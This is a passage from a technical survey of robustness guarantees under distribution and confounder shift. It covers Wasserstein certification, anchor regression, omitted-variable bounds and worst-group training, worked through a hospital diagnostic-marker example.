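If an attacker changes every photograph slightly, none of the old photographs remain, so the total variation between the old and new data reaches its maximum of 1. The Wasserstein distance stays small because each photograph has changed so little. Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts*, therefore reject divergences such as total variation as a measure of shifts to new data. They define new data as having no overlap with the old. Under a confounder shift, however, the two do overlap, since the hospital still receives the same kinds of patients in different proportions.

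Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, found a practical way to train against a Wasserstein ambiguity set. They used the fact that the worst loss within a distance ρ can be written with a price γ on movement:

max_{W(Q, P) ≤ ρ} E_Q[L] = min_{γ ≥ 0} ( γρ + E_P[φ_γ] )

φ_γ(z₀) = max_z ( L(z) − γ · c(z, z₀) )

In the second line, an attacker may change the case z₀ by any amount, but the penalty grows with the distance. If the loss is smooth and the penalty is large enough, the attacker's objective has a single maximum, which gradient steps find quickly. For each case, the training method takes 15 steps to improve the altered copy, then updates the model on the result. This is adversarial training with a penalty on distance instead of a hard limit. It takes 5 to 10 times as long as ordinary training, about the same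 as other forms of adversarial training.

Sinha and colleagues also proved that, with high probability, the worst loss within any distance ρ is at most γρ plus the average of φ_γ over the training data plus a term for sampling error. On handwritten digits, the bound without the sampling term was close to the measured worst loss near the distance reached in training, but they acknowledge that the full bounds may be too large for security-critical uses. For large attacks, γ is too small for the theory to apply, and their method did worse than its competitors.

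Kumar and colleagues needed no smooth network, because they add random noise to each input, as in randomized smoothing. Suppose two inputs have the same label and lie a distance d apart. If d is small, their noisy versions have similar distributions, so the model's chance of a correct answer can differ by at most some amount ψ(d). For normal noise with standard deviation σ, ψ(d) = 2Φ(d/2σ) − 1. Pairing old cases with new ones and averaging then gives

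| accuracy on P − accuracy on Q | ≤ ψ(W)

The last step uses the concavity of ψ, which means that the average of ψ(d) is at most ψ of the average distance.

The guarantee limits only the average change, so an attacker may leave some inputs alone and change others a lot. It also takes little compute, because the model sees only one noisy copy of each input. On CIFAR-10, computing a bound from 100,000 samples took about 25 seconds. Kumar and colleagues applied it to changes in colour, hue, brightness and saturation, measuring distance by the parameters of the change instead of by pixel differences. For hue, they chose noise whose distribution stays the same when all the hues rotate, so the guaranteed accuracy did not depend on the size of the shift. Noise that keeps one randomly chosen colour channel guaranteed 87.1% accuracy under colour shifts of any size.

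All of these attacks alter inputs. The guarantee does not cover the marker example, because Kumar and colleagues define the distance between cases with different labels as infinite, as Sinha and colleagues do in their experiments. The disease rate rises from 52% to 82%, so any pairing of the original cases with the shifted ones must match at least 30% of them with a case that has a different label. This makes the total distance infinite, which exceeds any finite limit on the shift.

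Suppose instead that exposure reversed the marker without making anyone ill, so that half the patients had the disease in both groups. The Wasserstein distance is then finite but large, at W = 4.5, because three quarters of the cases have to move by 6. With noise of σ = 1, accuracy could fall by up to 97.6 percentage points, so the bound guarantees nothing. With σ = 3 it guarantees 25% accuracy, but that much noise reduces accuracy on ordinary patients to about 80%. If exposure moved the readings by 600 instead of 6, the Wasserstein distance would be a hundred times larger, while the total variation would still be 0.75. Even a small change in a hidden cause can produce a large Wasserstein shift if that cause strongly affects the input, as location does in a photograph.

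### Limits on named mechanisms

Distance-based sets treat all changes of the same size alike, however implausible some of them are. *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets* (Thams, Oberst and Sontag, 2022) describes the shift directly. Its example is a model that predicts disease partly from whether a doctor ordered a laboratory test. The model fails if the testing policy changes. In the paper's simulation, an alternative method that looks for the worst 20% of cases arrives at a policy of testing every healthy patient and no sick ones.

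Their own method adds a number δ to the log-odds of ordering a test, and δ can differ between sick and healthy patients. The developer limits the size of δ, and the resulting distributions form a parametric robustness set. The loss for a given δ follows from reweighting the training data, but the estimate becomes unstable when the weights are large. Thams and colleagues therefore approximate it with a quadratic:

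loss(δ) ≈ loss(0) + g · δ + ½ h · δ²

For a single shifting variable with no recorded causes, g is the covariance between that variable and the loss. All the terms come from training data, and standard algorithms find the worst δ quickly.

If the hospital had recorded exposure, it could use this method in the marker example. Adding 1 to the log-odds raises exposure from 5% to 12.5%. The quadratic predicts an error of 12.0%, and the real error is 12.6%. Reaching 80% exposure requires adding 4.33, for which the quadratic predicts an error of 66%, but the real error is 79.9%. The approximation is meant for small shifts and can badly underestimate the error for large ones.

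Thams and colleagues tested the method on computer-generated faces, with a classifier that predicts gender. They allowed changes in how attributes such as baldness and lipstick depend on each other, using 31 parameters with a combined length of at most 2. Accuracy fell from 91.2% to an average of 87.4% under the shifts that the method found. One typical shift raised the share of older women who are bald from 4.7% to 10.9%, and it reduced accuracy more than any of 400 random shifts of the same size. Searching with reweighted data was over 200 times slower and found shifts that reduced accuracy only to 88.9%. With a limit of 8 instead of 2, accuracy fell by about 23 percentage points.

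These shifts are more realistic than those in a ball of distributions, and descriptions of them help a developer see what to worry about. But the method requires data on the variables that shift, so a hospital that never asked about exposure cannot use it.

### Bounding the effect of omitted variables

Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026), in *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift*, come closer to the hospital's situation. They assume that a developer has labelled data from the old population and unlabelled data from the new one, and that variables missing from the inputs may have shifted too. The usual estimate of the new loss adjusts only for the change in the inputs. Lin and colleagues add a margin for the rest:

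loss on the new population ≤ adjusted estimate + ρ · C_Y · C_D · σ · ν

The data determine σ, which measures how poorly the inputs predict the model's loss, and ν, which measures how much the inputs have shifted. The other three numbers describe the omitted variables. C_Y is how much they would help predict the loss, C_D is how much of the shift they account for that the inputs don't, and ρ is how strongly these two effects are correlated. C_Y and ρ are at most 1, but C_D has no upper limit.

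In the marker example the omitted variable is exposure. The adjusted estimate is about 7%, which is the error that a covariate shift would have produced, and σ · ν is about 0.25. Exposure almost completely determines which patients the model gets wrong, so ρ and C_Y are practically 1, and the bound becomes

7.3% + 25.0% × C_D

The true value of C_D is about 2.9, which gives 80%, almost exactly the real error. A hospital that assumed 0.5 would get 20% and think it was safe. It could not detect the mistake from its records until the correct diagnoses came in.

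Lin and colleagues tested the approach on GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI language model. They treated MATH, a standard collection of competition mathematics problems, as the old population and altered versions of its problems as the new one. The adjusted estimate was too optimistic, especially when the alterations changed a problem's logic and not just its numbers. Adding the margin could correct this, but Lin and colleagues found the right size by comparing the bound with the true score, which requires labels from the new population.

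They also trained simpler models to minimise the bound. Performance was best when the product ρ · C_Y · C_D was about 0.8 on a collection of sentences rated for emotion and about 0.06 on a collection of hateful comments. In both cases, performance eventually fell as the assumed hidden shift grew. The best values differ by more than a factor of ten, so developers have no obvious default.

Lin and colleagues had accidental shifts in mind, but the inequality also holds for deliberate ones, provided the three numbers are large enough. It requires unlabelled cases from the new population, so a hospital could use it only after an attack had begun.

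### Values of U that never occurred in training

Suppose the attacker releases a solvent that no patient in the training data had encountered. The likelihood ratio and the chi-square divergence both divide by the old probability, which is zero, so they are infinite. Lin and colleagues rule this case out by assuming that every combination of variables in the new population could also occur in the old one. Thams and colleagues' sets exclude it too, because adding a finite number to the log-odds of an event with probability zero leaves its probability at zero.

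Total variation and the Hellinger distance remain finite, as they did for the digits with swapped colours. If 10% of patients have been exposed to the new solvent and the others are as before, the total variation bound is 15.1%. The data contain no information about the newly exposed patients, so to stay valid the bound allows for an error on every one of them.

A very rare value of U causes almost the same problem. If one patient in 100,000 had the exposure in training and the attacker raises that share to 10%, the likelihood ratio is 10,000. For a model with an error of 5.1%, the likelihood-ratio and chi-square bounds then exceed 100%, while the total variation bound is still 15.1%.

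Sinha and colleagues see an advantage in Wasserstein sets including cases never seen before. This helps only if the new cases resemble old ones with the same label, and a new exposure may not produce such cases. *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified* (2025) studies linear models under shifts in directions that did not vary in training. Several sets of model parameters then fit the training data equally well but imply different errors after the shift, so the paper calculates the worst error over all of them. The result still depends on an assumed limit on how far the data can shift in the new directions.

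### Who can set the limit?

A model's developer has little basis for deciding how far U might move. Lin and colleagues suggest leaving out some of the available information, seeing how much difference that makes, and assuming that the missing variables matter about as much. This is sensible for accidental shifts, but an attacker has no reason to stay within what was normal in the past. Thams and colleagues warn that if the specified shifts leave out important real changes, the calculated worst case can create false confidence.

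In some problems, the data determine the limit. *Information-Theoretic Causal Bounds under Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) compares the outcomes of people who received a treatment with the outcomes if everyone had received it. A hidden confounder can make the two differ, but the paper limits the distance between them using only the probability of treatment. This works because the treated people are part of the population. If 60% of people received the treatment, their outcomes make up 60% of the distribution we would see if everyone had received it, however the confounder affects the other 40%.

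The hospital can use the same reasoning if it knows how many patients the attacker can influence. Suppose this share is at most m, and the other patients arrive as they always have. Even if the model is wrong about every patient the attacker sends,

e_Q ≤ (1 − m) · e_P + m

With m = 10%, the error is at most 14.6%. This bound needs no assumption about U. It covers new exposures and the attacker from the first section who searches for cases the model gets wrong and submits only those. To raise exposure from 5% to 80% by redirecting referrals, an attacker would have to supply about 79% of the patients, and the bound would then be 80.0%.

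The people who run admissions can estimate m, and they can lower it by limiting how many patients any one source may refer. For a solvent release, the relevant limit is the share of the population the release could reach, which environmental authorities rather than the developer would have to estimate. If neither group can rule out an attacker who reaches everyone, m is 1 and the bound is 100%.

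## What can be guaranteed when the causal structure limits the shift?

The bounds in the previous section allow for many changes that no attack on a hidden cause could produce. A developer who knows something about how the variables influence each other can rule some of these out. The most useful result is anchor regression, a method for linear models that gives the exact worst-case error when an attacker shifts a hidden confounder. The guarantee holds if earlier data contain shifts in the same direction and the confounder's effects simply add to the other variables. It fails in the marker example because the confounder's effects there are not additive.

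### Predicting from causes alone

Suppose Y is a function of its direct causes plus independent noise, and a model has learned this function. An attacker who intervenes on the inputs changes their equations but not the equation for Y, so the model's error stays the same however far the inputs move. A model that relies on an effect of Y does not have this guarantee, as Cai and colleagues found with CADE.

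Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018), in *Anchor regression*, state this as a worst-case result. If an attacker can intervene on the inputs as strongly as they like, the linear model with the lowest worst-case squared error is the one that uses the causal coefficients. One of their examples has a single input X and a hidden confounder, which they write as H instead of U:

X := A + H + ε_X

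Y := X + 2H + ε_Y

Here A is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and H and the ε terms are independent normal variables with variance 1. The causal coefficient of X is 1, but ordinary least squares, which minimises the squared error in training, gives 5/3 because a high X usually comes with a high H, which raises Y further. The least-squares model has a training error of 3.67, compared with 5 for the causal model. If an attacker adds 3 to every X, the least-squares error rises to 7.67 while the causal error stays at 5.

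The order reverses when the attacker adds 3 to H instead. The causal model's error rises from 5 to 41, and the least-squares error from 3.67 to 19.67. The causal model omits H, which is a cause of Y, so H's effect is part of the model's noise, and a shift in H changes that noise. The least-squares error rises less because least squares uses X partly as a proxy for H. In a similar comparison by Rothenhäusler and colleagues, the causal coefficient did worse than least squares at every strength of shift in H.

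A developer often doesn't know which inputs are causes. Invariant causal prediction, a method by Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, looks for them by searching data from several environments, such as different hospitals, for a set of inputs whose relation to Y is the same in every environment. García Meixide and Ríos Insua (2025), in *Predictive posteriors under hidden confounding*, point out that this approach assumes there are no hidden confounders, which can make it select inputs that are not causes or discard ones that are. The number of tests also grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

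### Anchor regression

Rothenhäusler and colleagues use a recorded variable that they call an anchor. An anchor A influences other variables in the system, but none of them influences it. The clinic that a patient attended could be an anchor, or the batch in which a laboratory processed a sample. The developer needs A only for training, not for later predictions. The model behind the theorem is

(X, Y, H) := B · (X, Y, H) + ε + M · A

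The matrix B contains the linear effects of the variables on each other, and M contains the effects of the anchor. The developer does not need to know either. The anchor may act on X, Y or H, and is most useful here when it changes the confounder. CiiV, the defence by Tang and colleagues, places a much stronger requirement on its instrumental variables, which must be independent of the confounder.

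Let r = Y − bᵀX be the error of a model with coefficients b, and let P_A r be the part of this error that A predicts. Anchor regression chooses b to minimise

E[(r − P_A r)²] + γ · E[(P_A r)²]

With γ = 1, the two terms add up to the ordinary squared error. A larger γ penalises errors that differ systematically between clinics or batches. To fit the model, a developer multiplies the part of X and Y that A predicts by √γ, leaves the rest as it is, and runs ordinary least squares on the result.

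The theorem concerns an attacker who replaces the anchor's contribution M · A with a shift v. For every b,

E[(r − P_A r)²] + γ · E[(P_A r)²] = max_{v ∈ C} E_v[r²]

C = { v : vvᵀ ⪯ γ · M E[AAᵀ] Mᵀ }

The condition for C means that, in every direction, the squared size of v is at most γ times the mean square of the anchor's contribution in training. The attacker can therefore scale up the variation the anchor caused in training by a factor of up to √γ, but cannot shift the variables in a direction in which the anchor never shifted them. If the anchor affected H, C includes shifts of H.

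The proof uses the model's linearity to write the error as r = wᵀ(ε + M · A), where the weights w depend on b. The anchor is independent of the noise, so it contributes wᵀM E[AAᵀ]Mᵀw to the squared error. After the attack, this contribution becomes (wᵀv)², whose maximum over C is exactly γ times the old value. The result is therefore an equality, whereas the bounds in the previous section could be far above the real error.

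The theorem covers deliberate attacks as well as accidental shifts, since it holds for every b and the attacker may study the finished model before choosing v. But v must be independent of the noise ε. The theorem therefore does not cover an attacker who tries individual cases and keeps the ones the model gets wrong, because that selects on the noise.

### A worked case

The simplest example in which the hidden confounder itself shifts has one anchor, one hidden variable and one input:

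H := A + ε_H

X := H + ε_X

Y := H + ε_Y

A and the three noise terms are independent and have mean zero and variance 1. X has no effect on Y, so the causal coefficient is zero. The error of a model that predicts bX is

r = (1 − b) · H + ε_Y − b · ε_X

If the attacker replaces A with a shift whose mean square is s, the mean square of H becomes s + 1, and the squared error is

(1 − b)² · (s + 1) + 1 + b²

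Suppose the attacker can make s as large as 10, ten times its value in training. Anchor regression with γ = 10 then minimises 11(1 − b)² + 1 + b². Setting the derivative to zero gives 11(1 − b) = b, so b = 11/12. The table compares this coefficient with others, including under an attacker ten times stronger than the developer expected.

| Coefficient b | Training | Shifts up to 10 | Shifts up to 100 |
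|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (causal) | 3.00 | 12.00 | 102.00 |
| 2/3 (least squares) | 1.67 | 2.67 | 12.67 |
| 11/12 (anchor, γ = 10) | 1.85 | 1.92 | 2.54 |
| 1 (anchor, γ → ∞) | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

The model with b = 11/12 has a training error of 1.85, compared with 1.67 for least squares, but its worst-case error is 1.92 instead of 2.67. With b = 1 the confounder cancels out, because H raises the prediction and the outcome by the same amount. The error is then 2 for every possible shift of H, which is a stronger guarantee than any that assumes a limit on the size of the shift.

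The error formula depends on H only through its mean square. It therefore also covers an attacker who selects cases by their value of H, for example by redirecting referrals, as long as the mean square stays within the limit.

The coefficient of 1 is invariant, because the average error is the same for every value of A, but it is not causal. The stable relation here runs through the confounder, although methods that look for stable relations across environments are often presented as a way to find causes. Using this relation protects the model, while the true causal coefficient performs worst in every column.

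### How large should γ be?

Rothenhäusler and colleagues also interpret γ without a causal model. If X, Y and A are jointly normal and A is one-dimensional, the objective equals a percentile of the average squared error given A. For instance, minimising the objective with γ set to 3.84 minimises the 95th percentile.

They tested this idea on 17,379 hourly counts of bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C., from 2011 and 2012. The model predicted rentals from temperature, humidity and wind speed, and the anchor was the date. A γ of about 2 gave the lowest 90th percentile of the daily error, about 10% lower than with least squares. On the days with the smallest errors, a γ below 1 worked better. They recommend choosing γ by cross-validation, which means fitting the model on some days and testing it on others. This assumes that future variation will be similar to past variation.

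An attack need not resemble even the worst shifts in past data, so γ has to reflect what the attacker could do. Choosing a limit on the shift in the previous section posed the same difficulty, but a mistake here may do much less harm. In the worked case, the error never exceeds 2 when γ is set too high, and it is only 2.54 when γ is set to 10 and the shift is 100.

### Why the anchor has to move the confounder

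Without the anchor, no amount of data would reveal that the right coefficient is 1. In the worked case X and Y each have a variance of 3, and their covariance is 2. If all the variables are normal, these numbers describe the data completely. But they also fit the equations

X := c · H + noise

Y := H / c + noise

for any c² between 2/3 and 3/2, as long as the noise variances are adjusted to match. H cancels out when b = 1/c², which can be anything from 2/3 to 3/2. Whatever coefficient the developer picks, there are versions of the equations that fit the training data perfectly and in which a large enough shift of H makes the error as large as the attacker likes.

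The anchor resolves this because raising A by 1 raises X by c and Y by 1/c on average. Dividing the change in Y by the change in X gives 1/c², the coefficient the developer needs.

Linearity matters too. If past shifts moved H only between −3 and 3, two functions that agree on this range but differ beyond it fit the data equally well. A linear model assumes that the effect continues in a straight line. Without an assumption of this sort, no method can guarantee anything about a shift to 10.

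### Hidden causes that never moved

An anchor may move one hidden cause and not another. Suppose that a second hidden variable G, with variance 1, raises X and lowers Y, and that the anchor does not affect it:

X := H + G + ε_X

Y := H − G + ε_Y

The squared error now has an additional term, (1 + b)² times the mean square of G. The next table compares an attacker who replaces A with a shift of mean square 10, as before, to one who leaves A alone and adds a shift of the same size to G.

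| Model | Coefficient b | Training | H shifted | G shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | 0 | 4.0 | 13.0 | 14.0 |
| Least squares | 1/4 | 3.8 | 8.8 | 19.4 |
| Anchor, γ = 10 | 10/13 | 4.8 | 5.3 | 36.1 |

Anchor regression gives the best protection against a shift in H and the worst against a shift in G. The method puts more weight on X to cancel H, and every increase in that weight makes a shift in G more harmful. Its theorem still holds because shifts in G are outside the set C. An attacker who knows which hidden causes varied in the training data would shift one that didn't vary.

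Knowing about G would only partly solve the problem. H cancels when b = 1 and G cancels when b = −1, so a model with a single input cannot cancel both. It would need another input that H and G affect in different proportions.

*Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified*, by Kostin, Gnecco and Yang, calculates the best possible guarantee when some directions are new. The inputs are X = A + η and the outcome is Y = β*ᵀX + ξ, where hidden confounding makes η and ξ correlated. Unlike the attacker in these examples, the attacker in this model can act only on the inputs, by shifting A. The model explicitly excludes interventions on Y or on the hidden confounder, so the result does not apply to confounder shifts.

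The training data determine the coefficients β* only in the directions in which A varied, so the worst-case error is infinite unless something limits the rest. Kostin and colleagues assume that the length of β* is at most C. The unknown part of β* then has a length of at most C_ker = √(C² − ‖β_S‖²), where β_S is the known part. For a model with coefficients β, the worst-case error is

γ′ · (C_ker + ‖Rᵀβ‖)² + γ · (β_S − β)ᵀ M_seen (β_S − β) + error without any shift

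The middle term covers shifts in familiar directions, which the matrix M_seen describes. The first term covers shifts of mean square γ′ in new directions, which are the columns of R.

For example, suppose there is one new direction, the true coefficient in it lies between −1 and 1, and least squares estimates it as 0.5. In the worst case the true value is −1, so the model is off by 1.5 for every unit of shift. A shift of mean square 10 then adds 22.5 to the error. A coefficient of zero is off by at most 1, so the same shift adds no more than 10.

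Once new shifts are large enough, the best model therefore gives no weight to the inputs in those directions, which Kostin and colleagues compare to abstaining. For smaller shifts, it still gives these inputs some weight. Even the best model's error grows in proportion to γ′, and no method can avoid this growth without further information about the new directions.

They tested the approach on measurements of gene activity in single cells. For each of 28 genes, a model predicted its activity from that of the three genes most strongly correlated with it. The training data included ordinary cells and cells with one of these three genes switched off. When the test cells had the same gene switched off, anchor regression and a related method, DRIG, did best. When some of the test cells had a different gene switched off, both did worse than ordinary least squares. The model that allowed for new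 directions did better than all three, and its lead grew with the share of new interventions. The table above shows the same pattern, although here the new interventions were on inputs.

DRIG (distributionally robust invariant gradients), by Shen, Bühlmann and Taeb, uses changes in the spread of the data as well as in the averages. For example, if a hidden cause has the same average at two clinics but varies much more at one of them, comparing only the clinics' averages gives no information about its effects, but DRIG can use the extra variation. According to Kostin and colleagues, DRIG still protects only against shifts in directions that the training environments covered.

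### When the confounder reverses a relationship

In the marker example, anchors could move the hidden cause, but the effect of that cause is not additive. Suppose the hospital has two clinics of equal size. No patients at one clinic have been exposed to the solvent, and 10% at the other have, which gives the usual average of 5%. The hospital records which clinic each patient attended but not whether they were exposed, so it can use the clinic as an anchor.

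Exposure at each clinic is 5 percentage points away from the average. Raising it to 80% is a change of 75 points, 15 times as much, so γ should be 15² = 225. With the disease coded as +1 and its absence as −1, anchor regression then gives the marker reading a coefficient of 0.12. If the theorem applied, the squared error after the attack would be at most 1.16, but it is 1.50. Predicting the training average for everybody would have an error of only 0.95. If the hospital diagnosed disease whenever the prediction was positive, it would still be wrong for about 80% of patients.

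The guarantee fails because exposure reverses what a reading indicates about Y. In the linear model, a hidden cause can raise or lower X and Y, but the relationship between them is the same at every value of that cause. Anchor regression accounts for differences between the clinics' averages and assumes that the rest of the pattern stays the same.

A check that Rothenhäusler and colleagues call anchor stability would at least have warned the hospital. It compares the coefficients for γ = 0, which are estimated only from variation within clinics, with those for γ → ∞, which make the error as similar as possible across clinics. They prove that if the two sets agree, no hidden confounder links X and Y, and the error stays the same under any shift in the directions the anchors cover. The proof assumes a linear model without feedback loops, in which an anchor acts directly on every input and no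 two effects cancel exactly.

In the marker example, the two coefficients have opposite signs. The coefficient is 0.27 within clinics, because a high reading usually means disease, and −0.33 between clinics, because the clinic with the lower average reading has more disease. This difference is a good reason to investigate before an attack occurs, but it does not prove that there is a hidden confounder, since the clinics' disease rates could differ for another reason. The hospital would need several thousand patients from each clinic to detect the difference reliably, because the average readings differ by only 0.24 and individual readings have a standard deviation of about 3.2.

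The hospital should not adopt the negative coefficient either, because a model with that coefficient would be wrong for 95% of patients before the attack, though for only 20% after it.

### Can unlabelled data from the new population replace an anchor?

García Meixide and Ríos Insua work on a method called generative invariance, which uses labelled data from the old population and unlabelled inputs from the new one. It separates the effect of X on Y from the association that hidden confounding produces:

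Y ≈ β · X + K · (X − average of X)

The second term averages to zero, so the average of Y divided by the average of X is β, and the slope of Y on X is β + K. This works only if the average of X isn't zero. With several inputs, the developer needs training environments whose averages point in as many different directions as there are inputs. To predict in the new population, the method uses the new average of X and rescales K for the new variance.

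Their 2025 paper adds a Bayesian version that gives a range of plausible outcomes instead of a single prediction. If the averages barely meet the condition, the data provide little information about β and K separately. The earlier version of the method then becomes numerically unstable, while the Bayesian estimates revert to the developer's initial assumptions. García Meixide and Ríos Insua report that in simulations the ranges contained the true outcome about as often as intended.

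The method assumes that the unexplained part of Y has mean zero and the same covariance with X in both populations. A confounder shift violates the zero-mean assumption. In the worked case with a single hidden variable, suppose an attacker adds √10 to H and the developer already knows that β is zero. The method treats the resulting √10 rise in the readings as a change in X that has no effect on Y, so it subtracts √10 from each reading before predicting. Because the attack also raises Y, the squared error is 11.67, compared with 2.78 for least squares without any correction and 2 for the model with b = 1.

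The correction is right if the attacker raised X alone but harmful if the attacker raised H, and the unlabelled readings are the same in both cases.

### Does a causal model do better in a new hospital?

*Position: Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is the Solution* (Binkyte, Sheth and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers need causal knowledge to make models robust, fair and private at once. But the model that used the full causal graph was not the most robust in the paper's simulation.

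The simulated task is to predict whether a patient will return to hospital within 30 days. A laboratory measurement and the hospital's policies affect the outcome. Each hospital's equipment also leaves a characteristic artefact in the data, which does not affect the outcome. The graph-based model used only the laboratory measurement and the identity of the hospital. The researchers trained it on two hospitals and measured the accuracy of its predicted probabilities in a third.

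A second model did better in the third hospital, although it kept the artefact as an input. Binkyte and colleagues count this model as partly causal because its training included patients whose insurance type had been redrawn as if they belonged to the other age group. It was also trained to do well in the worst of six hospitals, including four synthetic ones that the first model never saw. They attribute its success to this variety, so the result is not a fair test of causal against non-causal models. The graph-based model did best on the other four measures: accuracy on familiar hospitals, fairness, privacy and explainability, although the explainability measure favoured it by design.

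The graph may also have been little help in the third hospital because a causal graph shows that the hospital affects the outcome, but not by how much in a hospital that contributed no data. In the simulation, hospital policy changes the log-odds of readmission by 0.2 in the first hospital, 0.8 in the second and −0.3 in the third. A model that treated the hospital's number as a quantity would extrapolate from the first two to about 1.4 for the third. The simulation had no hidden confounder, nobody chose the third hospital to make the models fail, and all the results come from a single set of parameters.

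Training on varied hospitals helps against a confounder shift only if the hidden cause also varies among them. If exactly 5% of patients at both clinics had been exposed to the solvent, for example, the hospital would find nothing wrong however long it compared the clinics. Binkyte and colleagues warn that when all environments share the same confounding, a method that looks for stable patterns may settle on a spurious one. Rahiminasab and colleagues, who study shifts of U itself using an imperfect proxy, likewise require training populations whose distributions of U differ sufficiently.

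## How much does recording the confounder, or a proxy for it, help?

In the marker example, the hospital could have asked its patients about exposure to the solvent. With truthful answers from every patient, including new ones, its error would be about 0.1% at any exposure rate. With answers only from the patients in its training data, the best error it could guarantee would be about 36%. A proxy, a recorded variable that carries information about U, can improve on 36%, but an attacker may be able to manipulate the proxy too.

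### Exposure recorded in training only

The overall error is a weighted average of the stratum errors, so it cannot exceed the larger of the two. An attacker who can choose any exposure rate can raise the overall error to that value. The best fixed rule therefore minimizes the larger stratum error.

Let a be the chance that the rule predicts disease for a positive reading, and b the chance that it does so for a negative one. Ignoring the few readings that noise carries across zero, the stratum errors are

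unexposed: e₀ = 0.5(1 − a) + 0.5b

exposed: e₁ = 0.9(1 − b) + 0.1a

The hospital's current rule has a = 1 and b = 0, which gives e₀ = 0 and e₁ = 1. Raising b is the most efficient way to reduce e₁, because e₁ falls by 0.9 for every 0.5 added to e₀. Lowering a would cut e₁ by only 0.1 for the same increase in e₀. With a = 1, the two errors are equal when 0.5b = 1 − 0.9b, so b = 5/7 and both errors are 5/14, or 35.7%.

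The hospital must therefore predict disease for five in seven patients with negative readings. If it knew only the sign of the reading, it would have to pick them at random. With the exact reading, it can instead move the cutoff from 0 to about −3.57. Healthy unexposed patients and sick exposed ones have the same distribution of readings, so the noise in the reading has the same effect as picking at random.

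No rule based on the reading can guarantee an error rate below 35.7%. When 35.7% of patients have been exposed, a patient with a negative reading is as likely to be sick as healthy, and every such rule is wrong at least 35.7% of the time.

With the guarantee, the error is 36% even when nobody attacks, compared with 5.1% for the current rule. The current rule's error roughly equals the exposure rate, so the hospital should keep that rule if no attacker could raise exposure above 36%.

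### Worst-group training

For models with many parameters, developers can search for such a rule with worst-group training, also called group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation):

minimise over θ: max_u E[ L(θ, X, Y) given U = u ]

Unlike the distance-based ambiguity sets, this objective accounts for how a particular model's loss varies with U. It covers every mix of the recorded groups, but not values of U that never occurred in training.

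*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa and Hashimoto, 2019) found that the method fails when applied naively to large neural networks. Such a network can fit its training data perfectly, which makes the training loss almost zero in every group. The method then has almost no loss left to reduce, although the network may still do badly on new cases from the worst group. Stronger regularisation, either a larger penalty on the weights or stopping training early, prevents the perfect fit. With it, accuracy in the worst group rose by 10 to 40 percentage points on one language task and two image tasks, while average accuracy stayed high.

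A later comparison was less favourable. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (Tan, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 training methods on text from different sources, such as clinical notes from two sites. It examined provenance shift, in which the relation between a text's source and its label changes. In training, the positive label was about four times as common in one source as in the other, and the test data reversed this. Averaged over three datasets, accuracy in the worst group was 57% with both ordinary training and worst-group training. Discarding training texts until source and label were unrelated gave 65%.

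This may be partly because Tan and colleagues used worst-group accuracy to choose the settings for every method, so even ordinary training benefited from the group records. Provenance shift also changes P(Y given U), whereas confounder shift changes P(U). To guard against both shifts in the marker example, the hospital would need a separate group for each combination of exposure and diagnosis, and the best guarantee would be 50%, no better than a coin toss.

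### Counterfactual invariance

Tan and colleagues connect robustness to provenance shift with counterfactual invariance. Write X(u) for the input a case would have had if somebody had set the confounder to u and left everything else alone. A model f is counterfactually invariant if

f(X(u)) = f(X(u′)) for all u and u′

A classifier of clinical notes would meet this condition if it ignored the acronyms and habits of phrasing that distinguish one hospital from another. Tan and colleagues prove, under assumptions about the causal graph, that such a model's error stays the same when P(Y given U) changes, provided the overall frequency of each label does not change. Nobody can observe the same note as written at two hospitals, so developers aim for a weaker condition they can check, which is that predictions are independent of U among cases with the same label.

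This condition suits problems in which the input contains enough information about the label without the traces of U. In the marker example, it would make the reading useless, because sick patients have readings around +3 or −3 depending on exposure, and the rule would have to predict disease equally often for both groups. Predicting disease for everybody satisfies the condition, but the error is 48% at 5% exposure and 18% at 80% exposure. The error changes because the attack also changes how common the disease is, which the theorem assumes is fixed.

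### Estimating the new exposure rate

A hospital that knew exposure had risen to 80% could get its error rate well below 36%. At 80% exposure, disease is the better guess whether the reading is positive or negative, so the best rule predicts disease for everyone and is wrong only for the 18% of patients who are healthy.

*Adapting to Latent Subgroup Shifts via Concepts and Proxies* gives the general formula for this adjustment. With p for probabilities in the old population and q for the new one,

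q(y given x) ∝ Σ_u p(y given x, u) · p(u given x) · q(u) / p(u)

At a reading of −3, exposed patients' weight is multiplied by 16 and unexposed patients' weight by 0.21, which raises the chance of disease from 9% to the 88% calculated in the first section.

The only unknown is the new exposure rate, which the hospital can estimate from readings without diagnoses. Its training records show that about 50% of unexposed patients and 90% of exposed ones have negative readings. If 82% of new patients have them, then

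exposure rate = (0.82 − 0.50) / (0.90 − 0.50) = 80%

When U takes more values, the same calculation becomes a system of linear equations. The developer can repeat the calculation for each new population without retraining the model.

The estimate assumes that only the exposure rate has changed, and an attacker can exploit this. Suppose the attacker leaves exposure at 5% but sends more healthy patients, until 82% of readings are negative. The hospital would again estimate 80% exposure and predict disease for everybody. That would be wrong for 78% of patients, whereas the original rule would be wrong for about 5%. Adjusting to the readings can thus create a vulnerability that the original rule did not have.

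### Exposure recorded for every patient

If the hospital also knows each new patient's exposure, it can use the ordinary rule for unexposed patients and the reverse rule for exposed ones. P(Y given X, U) does not change under a confounder shift, so a model that receives both X and U needs no adjustment. Each false answer about exposure can make at most one prediction wrong, so if attackers falsify a share s of the answers, the error is at most 0.1% + s.

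### Why some record of U is necessary

Tan and colleagues call the problem mathematically intractable if the confounder is entirely latent and has no proxy. They therefore assume that the developer has recorded the confounder for the training and validation data, and they recommend planning for confounders before collecting data.

Fitting a more elaborate causal model does not remove this obstacle. *A Causal Bootstrap for Diverse Image Generation Under Unobserved Confounding* (Chen, Ruan and Zhang, 2026) uses pictures of digits in which a hidden variable influences both the digit and the background colour. Different causal models can fit such pictures equally well yet predict different colours when somebody chooses the digit. But when Chen and colleagues trained one existing causal model repeatedly from different random starts, they got nearly identical answers. A developer could easily mistake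 this agreement for evidence that the data determine the answer.

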